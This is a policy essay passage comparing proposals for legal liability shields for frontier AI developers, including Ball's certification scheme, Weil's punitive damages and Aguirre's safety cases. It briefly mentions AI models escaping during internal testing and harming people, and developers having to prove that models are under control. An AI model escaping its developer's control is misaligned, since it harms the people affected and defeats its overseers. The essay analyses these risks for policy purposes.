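In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were required only if such a model could also work on its own for long periods. The framework's wording was ambiguous enough to support either reading. If OpenAI had also had a liability shield that depended on following its framework, it would have benefited from the ambiguity of its own wording.

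Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer keeps its promises. A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues used only public information to score 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. The average score for protecting models from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security without disclosing it, since describing defenses in public can help a thief. A certifier with confidential access could tell these companies apart from the careless ones.

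### What developers have changed without a shield

Developers sometimes accept large costs without any promise of immunity. In September 2026, for example, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

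Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay may not have improved safety much, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

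The decisions alone don't show why the companies made them. OpenAI was facing lawsuits from several sources, so fear of liability may have contributed, and a shield might have weakened that fear. Both companies also had customers, regulators and employees to think about. But the decisions do show that developers will sometimes give up time or revenue for safety without first getting legal protection.

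### The case for trading protection for oversight

Ball's proposal is stronger than most shields because a developer would have to pass an outside check before getting any protection. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own technical standards. A developer could choose one and submit to its yearly audits. In return, it would be immune from tort claims over misuse by others, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw a developer's protection for breaking the rules, and the commission could withdraw the body's license.

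Ball argues that misuse of AI is a poor subject for tort law. Someone who loses money to a telephone swindler can't sue the phone company, because telephones have too many uses for the company to be liable for all of them. AI models have even more uses, so almost any crime might look foreseeable to a jury. He expects that without a shield, judges and juries with no technical expertise will write the first real standards for AI, based on whatever cases reach them.

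He also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on a model from Anthropic. If a business used Manus carelessly and hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target in an American court, even if it were the least to blame.

These are real problems, but the comparison with a phone company only partly fits, because a phone company doesn't design what callers say. Ball himself says that only the developer could take primary responsibility for tasks such as monitoring for illicit requests and making models hard to manipulate. A company that can detect and refuse a request for help with a weapon is more like a pharmacist than a power utility. Ball also points out that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program for vaccine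 injuries. But his outline includes no such program, so victims of misuse might get nothing from a certified developer.

Kierans and colleagues argue instead that standards and good records already help careful developers. American courts can treat a voluntary standard such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as evidence of reasonable practice. Developers that document how they manage risk can therefore reduce their exposure to lawsuits while letting outsiders see what they do. Kierans and colleagues say that strict documentation and outside validation helped innovation in aviation by making liability more predictable.

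If they are right, developers have a reason to follow standards even without a shield. But in the October lawsuits, the states are using OpenAI's safety promises against it. Hurwitz and Lu also found that a company's departure from its own safety policy can count as evidence of negligence. A developer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish as little as the law allows. This is the best argument for a carefully limited shield, which could reward a developer for making specific promises that would otherwise be legally risky, such as a commitment to stop training if a model passed a certain test.

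### The case for raising liability instead

In a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, Gabriel Weil proposed using punitive damages to close the gap between the harm a developer could cause and the amount it could pay. When a model causes harm that the developer can pay for, and the same kind of failure could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen.

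In the example above, the developer expects to escape $95 million a year in liability for the trillion-dollar catastrophe. The $200 million incident has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, so punitive damages of $4.75 billion per incident ($95 million divided by 0.02) would add the missing $95 million to the developer's expected annual liability. The developer could pay that, and it would have a financial reason to prevent the catastrophe too, as long as the same precautions reduce both risks.

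A jury would have little basis for estimating the chance of the catastrophe, and the right amount depends heavily on it. If the chance were 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the right amount would be $475 million, and if it were 1 in 1,000, the amount would be $47.5 billion, nearly everything the developer has. Current law is also an obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for especially bad conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will be constitutional. In the example, the award would be about 24 times the compensation.

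Weil's argument still points to a drawback of Ball's shield. After a small incident, victims can recover their losses in court, and courts can learn what went wrong. A shield that blocks suits over small incidents removes the developer's liability and also the warnings that courts' findings could provide.

Critics also worry that a shield would lock in standards before they are ready. Kierans and colleagues and Hurwitz and Lu both discuss the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a tugboat owner lost a lawsuit because the boat had no working radio receiver, although most tugs didn't have one either. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. If a statute had protected every owner who followed industry practice, this owner would have won, and others would have had less reason to buy radios.

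Frontier AI may be at a similar stage. If legislators had written a shield around the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, a developer could have earned protection without a numerical risk limit, because almost no developer had one. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, avoids this problem. A court would consider how independent and thorough a developer's testing was, but meeting a standard would not by itself defeat a claim. That keeps pressure on developers to improve, but it does not provide the certainty that Ball and the developers want.

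### Aguirre's middle course

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes first increasing liability and then offering relief from part of it. Strict liability would apply to AI systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. Anyone responsible for creating or hosting such a system could have to pay the full damages, and the responsible parties would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

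A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by making a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. A government agency, or an auditor it had credentialed, would have to approve the safety case. The developer could argue that the system was weak, narrow or unable to act on its own, or that it was powerful but reliably under control.

This shield removes less protection from victims than Ball's, because a careless developer would still be liable for negligence after an agency approved its safety case. Suppose a careful developer faces a 2 percent chance each year of a $200 million incident. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $4 million a year. If careful developers win half of all negligence suits, an approved safety case would save it $2 million a year. The developer would still have a reason to adopt the next inexpensive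 precaution, as the tugboat owner did.

Whether the plan is a middle course depends on how hard it is to get a safety case approved. The leading models are general and increasingly autonomous, so their developers would have to prove that the models are under control rather than that they are weak. Aguirre's standard for control is a guarantee of safety or a negligible level of expected harm, and researchers do not yet know how to demonstrate either for the most capable systems. He hopes companies will wait to build such systems until they can meet the standard. A developer that went ahead anyway could not get the relief, so for that developer the plan would amount to strict liability.

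Aguirre doesn't think liability is enough. He treats it as a quick first step, to be followed by licensing and limits on computing power. That is consistent with the arithmetic above, since strict liability would not make the developer in the example better able to pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

### How closely frontier AI resembles the fields already studied

Evidence from other fields supports some of these arguments better than others. It depends on which features of frontier AI matter most.

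| Feature | Frontier AI | Closest comparison | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | A handful | Makers of high-risk medical devices, rather than all the businesses in Ohio | Checking every firm in advance is affordable |
| Maturity of standards | Low and changing quickly | NIST's flexible security framework, rather than hospital encryption | A vague condition will lead to disputes or paper compliance |
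| Ability to check | Good for released models, poor for internal use | Children's apps for the former, hospital security tools for the latter | Outside tests can catch some false claims but not all |
| Size of harm | Possibly more than a developer owns | Nuclear power | Liability alone gives too little incentive, with or without a shield |

The small number of firms helps Ball's case the most, because a certifier with five clients would not build up a backlog like BBBOnLine's. But it would be less independent, because if all five paid the same fees, losing one would cost it a fifth of its revenue.

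Ball proposes a clever way to discourage lenient certifiers. If the government revoked a certifier's license for negligence, every developer it covered would lose its protection, so careful developers would have a reason to avoid careless certifiers. This might work well with 50 developers and 10 certifiers. But if four of the five leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits. A government that, like Ball, wanted its companies to stay ahead of China's might be very reluctant to do that.

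AI safety standards are still immature, which is an argument against any shield with a fixed checklist. The hospitals that adopted encryption in return for legal relief knew exactly what they had to do, but a developer asked to "manage catastrophic risk" does not. Letting certifiers compete to write standards, as Ball suggests, could produce better ones, but it could equally lead certifiers to choose the standards developers find easiest to meet.

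Outsiders are least able to check what happens inside the company. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, partly to build the next ones, without regulators knowing. Reyes and colleagues could test children's apps from the outside, but outsiders can't test an unreleased model. It therefore makes sense to leave developers fully liable, as Ball proposes, if a model escapes during internal testing and harms people.

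The small number of frontier developers also limits what anyone could learn from a shield. Researchers could not detect a modest effect of Ohio's law from 100 breaches before it and 100 after. With only five developers and hopefully no catastrophes, they would learn nothing from comparing accident rates. They would have to measure conduct directly, such as how often developers fix problems that testers find, and start measuring before the shield took effect.

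### Design choices for an AI shield

#### Outside verification

The evidence on paper compliance is a strong reason to require that someone the developer does not pay directly verify compliance before a harm occurs. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and the government could assign each one a certifier. This would give up some of the competition that Ball values, but it would stop developers from choosing a lenient certifier.

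Ball suggests other safeguards, such as requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. He concedes that much of the necessary expertise is inside the industry, so a very strict limit could leave certifiers unable to understand what they are checking.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would require developers to keep test results, incident reports and records of model behavior for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. A shield with the same condition would make it harder for a developer to win protection for a process it could not later document.

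#### Expiry dates

Ball proposes certifying the company rather than each version of a model, with an annual audit, because developers update their models almost weekly. That covers routine updates, but a developer that released a major new model every two months could release five or six between audits. Legislators could withhold protection from any model with a significantly new capability until the certifier had reviewed it. The FDA's experience with medical devices suggests that this review should be short, because otherwise developers would decide the shield was not worth the delay.

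The law itself could also expire, perhaps after five years. This would make the shield less valuable to developers because they would have less certainty. But legislators will write the first version with little knowledge of what works, and if the law has no end date, companies it protects will tend to defend it.

#### Limits based on the size of the harm

Legislators can limit a shield to smaller incidents or to larger ones. Ball suggests that protection could end, or shrink to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, for incidents above a threshold such as $500 million in property damage. The Illinois bill would protect developers only from claims arising from the largest disasters. The next table shows the invented developer's expected annual payments under these rules, in millions of dollars. It assumes that the developer qualifies for each shield and that every unprotected claim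 succeeds.

| Rule | $200 million incident | $10 billion incident | $1 trillion incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | 4 | 10 | 5 | 19 |
| Ball's full shield | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball's shield, with no protection above $500 million | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Shield only for harms of at least $1 billion, as in Illinois | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Liability capped at $10 billion per incident | 4 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
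| Weil's punitive damages | 99 | 10 | 5 | 114 |

The Illinois rule removes most of the liability a developer would otherwise face, while Ball's limit and a $10 billion cap like the one for nuclear accidents both preserve most of it. The cap could be paired with an insurance requirement so that victims would be paid. It also has the advantage of keeping developers liable for the smaller incidents that serve as warnings.

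Ball's limit also makes liability jump at $500 million. A developer would owe nothing for an incident that did $499 million of damage but $501 million for one that did $501 million, so both sides would fight over the estimate. Ball acknowledges that someone neutral would have to make that estimate. Treating the $500 million as a deductible would be simpler, since a developer whose model did $510 million of damage would then owe $10 million.

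#### Loss of protection for gross negligence

Ball would withdraw protection from developers that are grossly negligent, whereas the Illinois bill would withdraw it only from those that act recklessly or intentionally. Ball's rule is better for victims. It also gives developers a reason to keep up with their competitors' safety practices, because a court is likely to judge gross negligence partly by what others in the industry do.

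An exception for gross negligence makes the shield less certain. Lawyers for the victims of a serious attack would allege gross negligence in almost every case, and a judge often could not reject the allegation before the two sides had exchanged documents. Developers would still pay for years of litigation in some cases that they eventually won. Legislators could reduce the cost by presuming that a certified developer was not grossly negligent, and by letting victims overcome the presumption with evidence that the developer had misled its certifier or ignored the certifier's warnings. A court can answer those questions from the certifier's records, without deciding how safe a frontier model ought to be.
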